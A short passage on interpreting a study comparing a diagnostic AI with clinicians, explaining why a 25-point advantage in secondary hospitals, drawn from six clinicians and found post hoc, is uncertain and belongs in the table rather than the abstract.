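The largest advantage in the table, 25 points in secondary hospitals, is also the least certain. It comes from six clinicians, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. Its interval excludes zero, so the AI probably did better than doctors like these six, but the study gives no good evidence that the advantage is larger in secondary hospitals than in tertiary ones. The abstract would report the overall advantage and the unresolved comparison of juniors with seniors. The hospital result would stay in the table, to be tested in a study that recruits more doctors from secondary hospitals.
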